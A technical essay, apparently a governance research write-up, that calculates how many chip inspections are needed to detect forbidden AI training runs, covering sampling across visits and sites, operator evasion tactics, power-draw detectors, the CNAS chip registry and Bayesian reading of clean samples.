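This is probably good enough for runs barely over the threshold. An operator who stops at 1.01H risks exposure for a model that is hardly better than a legal one. Such a run may also result from an honest estimation error. A run of 1.5H is a more serious violation, and inspectors who want a 95% chance of catching it despite a slow finish should plan on the 92 reads.

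Declaration duties, extra snapshots and accepting lower confidence near the threshold don't address the size of the facility. Inspectors would still need 3,431 reads for a 95% chance of detecting a fully incriminating run of 10^25 FLOP in Colossus 2, unless regulators raise the threshold or inspectors can narrow down which chips could have been used for the run.

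## Spreading the reads over visits and facilities

Inspectors can spread the 3,431 reads for Colossus 2 over several visits, and operators can split a run across several buildings. Neither choice changes the chance of detection much, as long as inspectors keep reading the same fraction of chips everywhere. There are exceptions, which a careful operator could exploit.

### Several rounds instead of one

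Inspectors who come back regularly miss a run only if every round misses it. If they draw a fresh random sample each time, the overall miss probability is the product of the rounds' miss probabilities:

β = β₁ × β₂ × … × βᵣ

Dividing the reads into several rounds does not by itself change the chance of missing a training run. In the example facility, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP occupies 1,286 of the 200,000 chips, and one round of 465 reads has a 5% chance of missing it. (This is one read more than the exact 464, because the same chip can come up in more than one round.) A round of 155 reads has a 36.8% chance of missing it, so the chance that three such rounds all miss it is 0.368 × 0.368 × 0.368, which is again 5%.

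Inspectors should leave chips on the list after reading them. If they never read a chip twice, the operator can safely use every chip they have already read for a forbidden run. At 155 reads a month, the operator would have 1,286 safe chips in the ninth month, enough for the whole run.

The timing of the rounds matters more than their number. The next table gives the chance of catching the run with 465 reads if each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. In the last column, each chip's log holds only the latest ten hashes.

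| When inspectors read | Log keeps every hash | Log keeps the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 155 chips each on days 30, 60 and 90 of the run | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 465 chips on the last day of the run | 95% | 95% |
| 465 chips, 90 days after the run | 95% | 83% |
| 465 chips, 180 days after the run | 95% | 4% |

If the records last, inspectors can visit as late as they like, and the three monthly rounds do slightly worse than a single late one because 5% of the run's chips have no snapshot yet on day 30. If the records expire, a late round can be almost useless, and only regular visits protect against that.

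Monthly rounds are also better when inspectors want to stop a run before it finishes. They give inspectors a 61% chance of catching the run by day 30 and 86% by day 60, while a round on day 90 comes too late. These figures assume that the earliest snapshots already incriminate the operator, for instance because the operator should have declared the run before starting it.

Early rounds are less useful under a rule that forbids only training beyond the threshold. Suppose the operator does twice the permitted 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, at a steady pace on 2,572 chips. The run passes the threshold on day 45, so the reads on day 30 can't produce evidence of a violation. The three rounds catch the run 97.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for one round of 465 reads at the end.

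Training runs won't start and stop on inspection days. If a run begins halfway between two inspections, its chips have had less time to save a snapshot when inspectors first arrive. Shavit points out that this delays detection by at most one monitoring period, because the snapshots stay on the chips after the run ends.

If records last and nobody needs to stop the run, one round of 465 reads a year has a 95% chance of catching any 90-day run from that year. Inspectors who want the same chance within 90 days of the run's end need 465 reads every 90 days, or about 1,890 a year. The annual round is reliable only if runs really last 90 days.

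### Longer runs on fewer chips

An operator who spreads the run of 10^25 FLOP over 360 days needs only 322 chips. The annual round of 465 reads would catch this run 53% of the time instead of 95%. Inspectors who read 465 chips every 90 days would still catch it with 95% probability, because the run spans four rounds. Each round has a 47% chance of missing the run, so the chance that all four miss it is 0.47^4, or about 5%.

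Shavit examines this trade-off in general. Let b be the share of the chips that the run would occupy at its original length, s the number of reads per round, and k the factor by which the operator stretches the run. The stretched run occupies b/k of the chips and lasts k rounds, so the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks).

This assumes that every chip in the run has a snapshot whenever inspectors read it. In Shavit's calculations, the effect is largest for a run that would occupy 20% of the chips and a detection target of 90%. The usual formula then gives s = ln 0.1 / ln 0.8 = 10.3 reads per round, which is not rounded up to a whole number here.

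| Run stretched by a factor of | Share of chips | Chance that one round misses | Chance of detection over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 34% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 81% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 98% | 87.3% |

Detection never falls below 1 − e^(−bs), or 87.3%, however far the operator stretches the run. This is a relative loss of 3% from the original 90%. Shavit calculated the loss for stretches of up to 100 times and shares of up to 20%, and it stayed below 5%.

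The loss is small because stretching doesn't change the average number of hits. Inspectors do k times as many reads, and each is 1/k as likely to find a chip from the run, so the average stays at bs, about two hits in this example. For small runs the loss is tiny. With a target of 95%, the limit is 94.5% for the run of 10^26 FLOP and 94.95% for the run of 10^25.

The loss exceeds 5% for runs that would occupy more than about 30% of the chips. If the run would occupy half of them, detection could fall from 90% to 81%. Inspectors can avoid this by using the linear shortcut for the sample size, which is 2.3N/K for 90% detection or 3N/K for 95%. The shortcut gives slightly more reads than needed for a run that lasts one round, and exactly the right number for one that the operator stretches indefinitely. The run on 20% of the chips would require 12 reads per round instead of 11. Shavit's published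 table uses the shortcut, so its numbers already include this protection.

An operator who stretches a run to ten times its length also waits ten times as long for the model, and Shavit thinks the small reduction in risk is probably not worth the delay. But this protection depends on inspectors keeping up the same rate of reads for as long as the run might last. An operator who expects the inspections to stop after two years, or their budget to shrink, has a reason to go slowly.

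### Many chips for a short time

The opposite tactic, finishing quickly on many chips, doesn't help the operator either, because it leaves snapshots on more of them. Shavit's proof of this assumes that inspectors read the chips after the run.

If each chip works on the run for t days and saves f snapshots per day on average, the number of chips with evidence is

(H/a) × (1 − e^(−ft))/t.

The first factor is the total work in chip-days, which the operator can't change. The second falls as t grows, because a chip that has worked for longer is more likely to have a snapshot already, and another one adds nothing. It doesn't matter whether the extra chips work at the same time or take turns. (Shavit's printed proof omits a logarithm from a derivative, but the theorem still holds when it is put back.)

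At the extreme, an operator could use all 200,000 chips for the run of 10^25 FLOP and finish in 14 hours. Only about 5.6% of the chips would save a snapshot in that time, but that is 11,250 chips, almost nine times the 1,286 in a 90-day run. Inspectors would need 52 reads for a 95% chance of finding at least one of these chips. They could not stop the run, though, because it would be over before they arrived.

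Given both results, the operator gains little by changing the length of a run. A long run on few chips is only slightly harder to detect than a short run on many.

### Runs split among several sites

Splitting a run among sites helps an operator much more if inspectors visit only one of them. Suppose an operator has ten sites with 200,000 chips each and divides a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among them, using about 129 chips at each. Inspectors who read 465 chips at one site catch the run 26% of the time, compared with 95% if the whole run were at that site.

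If inspectors read 465 chips at each of the ten sites, they have a 74% chance of finding nothing at a given site, but only a 5% chance (0.74^10) of finding nothing at all ten. This brings the chance of detection back to 95% and takes 4,650 reads in total.

Splitting the run unequally between buildings doesn't help the operator either. If inspectors read the same fraction of the chips in every building (for this run, one in 430), each of the run's chips is equally likely to be sampled, so the chance of catching the run depends only on how many chips it uses in total.

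Regulators could promise to catch any forbidden run that takes place within one site, or any forbidden run at all, however the operator divides it among sites. In large facilities, the second promise takes almost no extra reads. Sampling each of the ten sites as if it were the only one takes 4,640 reads in total, and sampling all two million chips as a single facility takes 4,653.

The costs diverge when the sites are small compared with the run:

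| Sites and 90-day run | Reads to catch a run within one site | Reads to catch a run split in any way | Chance that the smaller plan catches an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites of 200,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP | 4,640 | 4,653 | 95% |
| 10 sites of 20,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP | 30 | 46 | 86% |
| 100 sites of 1,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 232 | 0% |

In the second row, a run confined to one site would fill 64% of it, so three reads per site are enough unless the operator spreads the run over all ten sites. In the third row, no single site is large enough for the run, so inspectors who considered each site separately would conclude that they had nothing to check, even though the 100 sites together have more than enough capacity for it.

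The promises also require different numbers of reads if they refer to a share of the chips instead of a threshold in FLOP. Catching a run on 1% of a facility's chips takes 299 reads whatever the facility's size, so checking ten facilities separately would take 2,990 reads, while catching a run on 1% of all their chips combined takes 299. But when the law sets a compute threshold, there is no reason to promise the same share at every facility.

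Inspectors can avoid these difficulties by drawing one sample from a combined list of all the chips. With 100 small sites and 232 reads, a site gets 2.3 reads on average, and about ten sites get none in a given round. That does no harm as long as the operator can't predict which sites those will be. If the chips differ in speed, inspectors should again make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed.

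A combined list also helps against operators who move chips between visits. If inspectors select and visit one site in January and another in February, the operator could move chips out of the second site before the February visit. If inspectors draw all the serial numbers at the same time, the operator has to produce each selected chip wherever it is.

The sites may also belong to different owners. Shavit worries that several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, especially if a government forces them to. An inspector who audits only one company would then be looking for a much smaller share of chips than the formula assumes. Shavit proposes monitoring all owners continuously and treating them as one large owner with access to the world's entire stock of chips. This requires many more reads, and Shavit considers it feasible only for the largest runs.

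### Inspecting the whole world's chips

In 2023 Shavit estimated the inspection work needed to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP. The calculation assumed 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

At that speed, a 30-day run needs about 1,286 chips, the same number as a 90-day run on H100s, because the chips are three times as fast and run for a third of the time. With 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, 95% of the chips have evidence, so inspectors need about 18,800 reads per round and 229,000 per year. Shavit's figure is 232,000 because it is based on a model that takes slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. At 1,000 reads per inspector per year, Shavit's figure would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

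Shavit imagined a stock of chips with the capacity of 30 million H100s, and the world has probably passed that already. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate during 2026, it would reach about 55 million by the end of the year.

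This number is rough because it depends on a rounded percentage and on growth continuing at the same pace. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects them to make little difference.

With 55 million H100 equivalents and Shavit's other assumptions, inspectors would need about 420,000 reads a year to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP. That would take 420 inspectors, one and a half times as many as the IAEA had. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 42 inspectors, and one at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would take about 4,200. Raising the target probability of detection from 90% to 95% adds 30% to each of these numbers.

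Less frequent rounds would save very few reads. Inspectors who came every 90 days instead of every 30 would have to plan for 90-day runs, which need a third as many chips, so each round would take about three times as many reads. In a year, the world's stock of chips could complete about 173,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP. A 90% chance of detection takes 2.3 reads for each of these possible runs, or about 399,000 reads, plus 5% if some chips haven't saved a snapshot yet. Inspectors could reduce this number only by raising the threshold, accepting a lower chance of detection, or finding evidence that some chips need fewer reads.

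A worldwide sample would concentrate on a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If reads are proportional to capacity, about 298,000 of the 420,000 would be of these five companies' chips. Inspectors couldn't ignore the other owners, because they hold about 16 million H100 equivalents (29% of 55 million), or 80 times the capacity of the example facility.

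### The CNAS chip registry

Researchers at CNAS published a similar calculation in the same year as Shavit, with a far smaller result. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes that BIS, the US export-control agency, keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample of them. CNAS wanted to know how many inspections would give 90% confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more chips out of a stock of one million. The formula is the binomial one:

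n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) = 229

To have a 90% chance of finding a smuggled chip in any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. CNAS would draw about 18 new chips every two weeks. Each draw would have a 17% chance of finding a smuggled chip, and the 13 draws in six months would together give the required 90%.

Owners would mail the selected chips to one of 30 US commercial offices abroad. Staff there would check the identity number and look for tampering, which CNAS expects to take less than ten minutes per chip. The deadline would be short enough that an owner couldn't bring a chip back from China in time. CNAS estimates the yearly cost as follows:

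| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 33 employees at $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| Replacement chips to lend to owners | $0.8 million |
| 500 inspections at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10.9 million |

Nearly all of this pays for staff and equipment that could handle 30,000 inspections a year. Ten times as many inspections would raise the total only to $11.8 million. The burden on data centers would also be small. CNAS expects about 5% of AI chips to fail each year, so an operator would remove about 100 faulty chips for every chip it removed for inspection.

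Shavit's number is hundreds of times larger because CNAS wants to know where chips are, whereas Shavit wants to know what they computed. In the CNAS program, a hit is a chip that the owner can't produce in time or that shows signs of tampering, so inspectors don't need snapshots or transcripts. Smuggled chips also stay missing, while a training run may occupy its chips for only a month. The CNAS list excludes chips in the United States. CNAS is also looking for a larger share of the chips, 10,000 in a million compared with about 1,300 in 10 million for Shavit.

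Today's list of exported chips would be much longer. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% of the 55 million H100 equivalents sold is about 10 million. CNAS had already estimated that a stock of 10 million chips would require about 5,000 inspections a year, so the program would still cost about $11.8 million. That is 6% of BIS's budget, which was $191 million according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

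But the original question probably has an answer by now. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is 29 times the amount CNAS wanted to rule out. If all 660,000 were on a list of 10 million, 34 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. A registry set up today would be more useful for detecting new losses and identifying the owners they come from.

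A small sample could detect large losses at a single company, as one case in Epoch AI's report illustrates. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but when NVIDIA checked its sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI doesn't treat the difference as proof of smuggling, but if 50,000 chips were missing, seven randomly selected serial numbers would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. At one inspection for every 2,000 chips, Megaspeed would have had 68 inspections a year.

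At CNAS's costs of $300,000 per inspector and $200 per read, Shavit's worldwide inspections, with 420 inspectors doing 420,000 reads, would cost roughly $210 million a year, more than the whole BIS budget. The real cost would probably be higher, since a ten-minute check of a serial number doesn't include retrieving snapshots or rerunning parts of a training run. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives $21 million a year.

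In its 2025 report, CNAS recommends software that would let owners prove remotely that their chips are not in China. If this worked reliably, BIS could check the location of every exported chip and would need far fewer physical inspections. The software would not reduce the 420,000 reads, because inspectors can't tell from a chip's location what it was used to train.

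## Reducing the number of reads with other evidence

Inspectors need 465 reads for a 95% chance of catching a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP in the example facility, because any of its 200,000 chips could have worked on it. If other evidence shows that 180,000 of them could not have joined a large run, the run's 1,286 chips must be among the remaining 20,000. They then make up 6.4% of the chips inspectors sample from instead of 0.64%, and 46 reads give the same chance of detection. Excluding 90% of the chips cuts the number of reads about tenfold, so a facility as large as Colossus 2 would need 343 reads instead of 3,431.

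### When the exclusion is wrong

The operator will know which chips inspectors have stopped reading. If some of those chips can join a large run after all, a dishonest operator will put the run on them. The run needs only 0.7% of the excluded chips, so even if the evidence is correct for 99% of them, the other 1% can still be enough for the whole run.

Inspectors should therefore keep reading a few excluded chips. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of revealing an error that affects at least 5% of the group. The next table gives the chance of catching the 10^25 FLOP run with and without these extra reads.

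| Part of the run on excluded chips | 46 reads of the other chips | With 59 extra reads of excluded chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 78% | 82% |
| 90% | 26% | 49% |
| All | 0% | 34% |

This takes 105 reads in total, less than a quarter of 465, but it could miss a run that is entirely on excluded chips. Catching such a run with 95% probability would take 418 reads in the excluded group, bringing the total to 464. An exclusion therefore saves reads only if inspectors can check the evidence for it in some other way. But a run at the larger threshold, 10^26 FLOP, would occupy 7% of the excluded group, and 59 reads there would catch it with 99% probability.

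### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers bandwidth limits one of the more promising ways to exclude chips. Inspectors would have the operator divide the facility into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each pod but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link is enough for answering users' questions, because only text goes in and out. But in a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and must keep exchanging gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights.

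Suppose a pod's outside link carries 20 megabytes per second, enough for 100,000 words at 200 bytes each. A model with 280 billion weights has 560 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per weight. Sending them once over this link would take almost eight hours, and ordinary training sends gradients thousands of times. A pod of 128 H100s training alone would also be too slow, since it would need about 900 days at full speed to do 10^25 FLOP. But it could do 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, so enforcing the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require smaller pods.

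Operators could set up such pods within a year using existing network equipment, according to the paper's estimate. Inspectors would check the cabling and install cameras without needing to see any code. The 180,000 excluded chips would form about 1,400 pods, so checking every pod once takes more inspections than the 418 reads it replaces. Inspectors would have to repeat the reads every 90 days, so checking pods could still save work over time, but only if cameras or seals keep the cabling unchanged after the first check.

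Bandwidth limits also restrict legitimate work, because a link slow enough to prevent training may be too slow for a service that produces images or video. If researchers find ways to train with much less communication, the limits may stop working. Chips designed only for running finished models may also be hard to exclude, because operators could probably repurpose some of the current ones for training.

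### Accounting for declared work

Compute accounting, in which inspectors verify the operator's register of its chips' work, can also reduce the sample. On its own it would have to cover 99.4% of the chip time to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, but inspectors who also read chips can stop much earlier. In the shortcut for the sample size, they count only the computing capacity that they have not accounted for:

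n ≈ 3 × (unaccounted FLOP)/H

If inspectors account for 90% of the time, 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP remain. That is enough for 15.6 runs of 10^25 FLOP, so they need about 47 reads.

This works whether the gap is 20,000 chips with no verified activity or a tenth of every chip's time. If only a tenth of each chip's time is free, the run must spread over 12,860 chips, which are as easy to find among 200,000 as 1,286 are among 20,000. But each chip then spends only nine days on the run. With a snapshot every ten days on average, 41% of those chips would have no snapshot from the run, and inspectors would need about 77 reads. Daily snapshots would bring the number back to about 46.

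Inspectors may struggle to confirm how much arithmetic a declared job took. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25 because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. Inspectors who can't verify the extra work have to treat it as unaccounted for. They also need access to code to rerun parts of the job. Bandwidth limits avoid these problems because they prevent a pod from joining a large run, whatever its chips are doing.

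### Network taps and tips

Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Operators could add some versions to existing hardware, though the strongest ones need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster did only the work its operator claimed.

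Taps at the edge of the data center are simpler but reveal less. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that hashes all data entering or leaving the building. They expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash. Such taps make it harder to get a secretly trained model out, but they don't directly prevent the training, so inspectors can't use them to exclude chips from a run inside one building. The taps could help with a run split among several sites, which would have to exchange data over the monitored cables.

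Baker and colleagues' scheme also draws on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. But a tip usually directs inspectors towards suspicious chips, so a false tip does much less harm than a mistaken exclusion. If an employee names a hall with 5,000 chips, 11 reads there have a 95% chance of finding a run on 1,286 of them. If the tip is false, inspectors waste 11 reads but lose no protection as long as they continue their regular sampling.

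### What power readings can rule out

Inspectors can put a power meter on a supply cable without trusting the operator's chips or software. If a hall draws no power, they can rule it out because its chips can't train anything, but chips in use are much harder to rule out.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation inspectors could miss if they know the declared work and the total energy used. Energy is an imprecise measure of computation because the energy used per operation varies. On the NVIDIA A100 tested, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the same meter reading can correspond to very different amounts of work.

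If inspectors have only the meter and a confirmed number format, they can't exclude hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do more operations per second in less precise formats. This upper bound combines several worst-case assumptions that may not be achievable together, but in a test on real hardware, hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity still passed the energy check.

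More information lowers the bound:

- If inspectors rerun the declared work on their own hardware to measure its energy use, it falls to 0.34.
- If they can also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two workloads measured in the study, and that the chip was never cold and idle, it falls to 0.059.

Both lower figures require inspectors to know how fast the chip's clock was running, and no method for determining this is ready to use. Without knowing the clock speed, inspectors who rerun the work still get a bound of about 1.

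In the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes up 6.4% of the facility's capacity, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes up 0.64%. If the bounds for one chip applied to the whole facility, the worst case of 116% would be 18 times the larger run. Even the most restricted case, 5.9%, would only just rule out the larger run, and it would leave room for nine of the smaller ones. The true bounds for a facility could be higher or lower. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips with their built-in energy counters and leave open how to calculate the bounds for many chips that share power and cooling equipment.

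Meters on individual chips could still reduce the number of reads. If a chip can hide at most 34% of its capacity, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least 3,783 chips instead of 1,286, so inspectors are more likely to find one of them. The next table gives the number of reads needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| Hidden work that the meter can't exclude, per chip | Reads for 10^26 FLOP | Reads for 10^25 FLOP |
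|---|---|---|
| 116% of capacity | 46 | 464 |
| 34% | 15 | 157 |
| 5.9% | Run does not fit | 26 |

These numbers assume a trusted meter on every chip, the same bounds for H100s as for A100s, and a snapshot on every chip in the run. The first row shows no saving because the meter does not tighten the limit already set by the chip's rated speed.

#### Recognizing training from its rhythm

Power readings may be better at revealing what kind of work the chips are doing. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even if its tempo drifts. In tests on simulated five-minute recordings from a data center, it detected at least 96% of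 training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second.

In simulations where operators tried to hide training, the most successful method escaped detection in 13% of runs over a full day of monitoring, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small-scale training experiments, this method needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

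These detection rates come from tests in which the main training run normally had 90% of the peak power allotted to AI work. The lowest share tested was 20%, and the detector still flagged every run at that level. In those tests, however, the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own regular patterns may have contributed to the result.

The two runs in the example facility would account for only about 6.4% and 0.64% of the load. Every simulated facility, including those that complied with the rules, contained four small training jobs that each used about 1.25% of the power, and Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold high enough to tolerate them. The run of 10^25 FLOP would have about half the share of one such job, so it would probably go unnoticed. To raise its share to 20%, inspectors would need a separate meter for every 6,430 chips, or 32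 meters in total, and all the run's chips would have to be on the same meter.

The detector also can't measure the size of a run, so it isn't much use where smaller runs are legal. It could help inspectors exclude halls where the operator claims to do no training. Even there, other work with a regular cycle can trigger it, and nobody has yet tested it on power readings from a real facility.

Sensors on individual chips can detect much smaller amounts of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a probe on the supply cable of one H200 recorded the current during permitted work, and a monitor then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 200,000 chips would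 produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording is flawed, the monitor can miss all hidden training while appearing to work normally.

### Remote reports backed by physical reads

Inspectors could collect records from every chip remotely and visit the facility only to look for false reports. If all 200,000 chips send their snapshot hashes to a trusted server, as Shavit's design allows, one accurate report from a chip used in the run can expose it. An operator who wants to hide the 10^25 FLOP run must therefore falsify the reports of all 1,286 chips it uses.

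A weak remote check on every chip can be as useful as a thorough check on a few hundred. If inspectors have an independent 0.23% chance of noticing each false report, they have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 1,286. Physically reading 464 of 200,000 chips gives the same protection, because each chip has a 0.23% chance of being selected.

The calculation fails if the same method of falsifying reports works on every chip. An operator who can convincingly falsify one report can probably falsify them all, and the remote checks would then find nothing. Physical reads protect against this because the inspector compares the log on the chip with the reports that reached the server and looks for tampering. If these reads have to catch the run without help from the remote checks, inspectors still need 464 of them for a 95% chance of detection. If inspectors have some confidence in the remote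 reports, they might accept a 50% chance from the physical reads, which takes 108.

Auditors can also sample the remote records at random. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of all records. They use the same binomial formula, with records in place of chips. Computers can do most of the checking, so a large sample of records takes far less effort than the same number of physical reads.

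Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines the two kinds of sampling. Network taps hash all the data, the operator stores the originals, and inspectors choose random records for an automated audit in a secure environment. Inspectors also examine random components for tampering, and people still have to guard the building and watch who touches the equipment. Cankaya wants the system to add less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware it monitors. The proposal is a working draft, and its unsolved problems include how to tell a false report from a technical fault. Cankaya argues that both sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, because an operator could otherwise dismiss evidence of cheating as a malfunction.

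## Judging a clean sample, a hit and a false alarm

Inspectors who read 465 of the 200,000 chips in the example facility and find no hit can put an upper limit on the share of chips that worked on a forbidden run. If that share is p and every such chip gives a hit, all 465 reads miss with probability (1 − p)^465. The limit is the share at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/465) = 0.64%.

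A run on a larger share of the accelerators would have escaped detection less than 5% of the time. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) uses the same formula to judge the reliability of nuclear weapons from tests without failures.

The rule of three approximates this limit without a calculator. Rearranging the shortcut for 95% detection, n ≈ 3N/K, gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the share K/N. For a clean sample of 465 chips, the limit is 3/465, or 0.65%, which is about 1,290 chips. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

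If a sample of its most sensitive items contains no defects, Los Alamos can state at 95% confidence that at least 97% of the items are good, Wendelberger explains. The inspectors in the example could likewise state at 95% confidence that at least 99.35% of the chips took no part in a forbidden run. If only half of the run's chips would have kept a usable record, the upper limit on the share of chips that took part doubles from 0.65% to 1.3%.

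Inspectors should not add together the limits from several sites. Suppose they read 465 chips at each of ten sites with 200,000 chips and find nothing. Each site could still contain up to about 1,290 of the run's chips. Adding these limits gives 12,900 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but a run that size would almost certainly have produced a hit somewhere. Pooling the 4,650 clean reads instead limits the run to 0.065% of the two million chips, or about 1,290 across all ten sites. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

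### From a clean sample to the chance of a run

The 95% is the chance of a hit if there was a run on at least 1,286 chips, not the chance that no run took place. To work out the chance that a run took place despite a clean sample, inspectors also need to know how likely a run was before they looked. Shavit's appendix leaves this out and converts the detection probability directly into a probability that the operator did not break the rule.

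Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance of a run. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a run, and the sample would miss 5 of them. The other 900 would also produce clean samples. Of the 905 clean samples, 5 conceal a run, which is 0.55%. With a prior probability π and a miss probability β, Bayes' theorem gives

chance of a run after a clean sample = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π).

| Chance of a run before sampling | After a clean sample, 50% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
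|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 33% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 82% | 31% | 8.3% |

If a sample has a 95% chance of detecting a run, a clean result means a 95% chance that there was no run only if inspectors initially put the chance of a run at 51%. If they were already 90% sure of a run, the same result still leaves a 31% chance that there was one. These figures are for a run of the minimum size, and larger runs are less likely to escape detection.

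Inspectors who don't want to choose a prior might treat every share of chips from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 465 clean reads, they would expect 0.21% of the chips, or 428, to have worked on a run. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives half as many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. Both neutral priors are also unrealistic for training runs, because the most likely number of chips in a forbidden run is zero and the next possible number is 1,286.

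Governments will probably disagree about the prior, because a rival will be more suspicious than an ally. An inspectorate can avoid this dispute by publishing only the detection probability and letting each government apply its own prior. Animal-health surveys also produce two separate numbers. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* distinguishes the chance of detecting an infection if there is one from the chance that the population is free of it.

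The chance of a run rises from 0.55% after the inspectors leave, because the operator could then start one. If there is a 2% chance of that every quarter, the figure reaches 2.5% by the next round of sampling, and another clean sample reduces it to 0.13%. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* used the same theorem to assess whether Georgia and Armenia were free of a viral disease of sheep and goats. It restricts its conclusions to the areas sampled, and a clean sample of chips likewise can't rule out a run in buildings that are not on the list.

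### What one hit proves

A snapshot can prove that a chip trained a model but may not show how large the run was. Inspectors who find an unexplained snapshot should therefore first demand the training transcript.

An operator hiding a training run could claim that training had not begun and the snapshot shows only random starting weights. Inspectors can check this if operators follow Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a known generator. A more elaborate fake would need a training transcript that produces exactly the shard in the snapshot. To make this harder, Shavit suggests that the chip log a hash of the settings and training data at the start of a run, so that the operator must commit to a transcript before knowing which weights the chip will save. This would be difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

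If the operator produces no transcript, inspectors can still estimate how many chips were involved. One hit in the original 465 reads gives an estimate of 430 chips, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to about 2,400. That range covers both a small experiment and a run well above 10^25 FLOP.

### Estimating the size of the run from a follow-up sample

A second, larger sample narrows the range. Inspectors can't match one shard to another without the transcript, so they count every chip with unexplained snapshots from the same period. If they read 2,000 chips and find 24, or 1.2% of the sample, that suggests K = 2,400.

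For the confidence interval, inspectors look for the values of K at which the result would just be surprising:

1. The upper limit is the K at which 24 or fewer hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is about 3,560.
2. The lower limit is the K at which 24 or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is about 1,540.

The interval is roughly the number of hits plus or minus twice its square root. This gives 14 to 34 hits, or 1,400 to 3,400 chips. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many reads. If some of the run's chips have lost their records, inspectors must also divide all these numbers by the read sensitivity.

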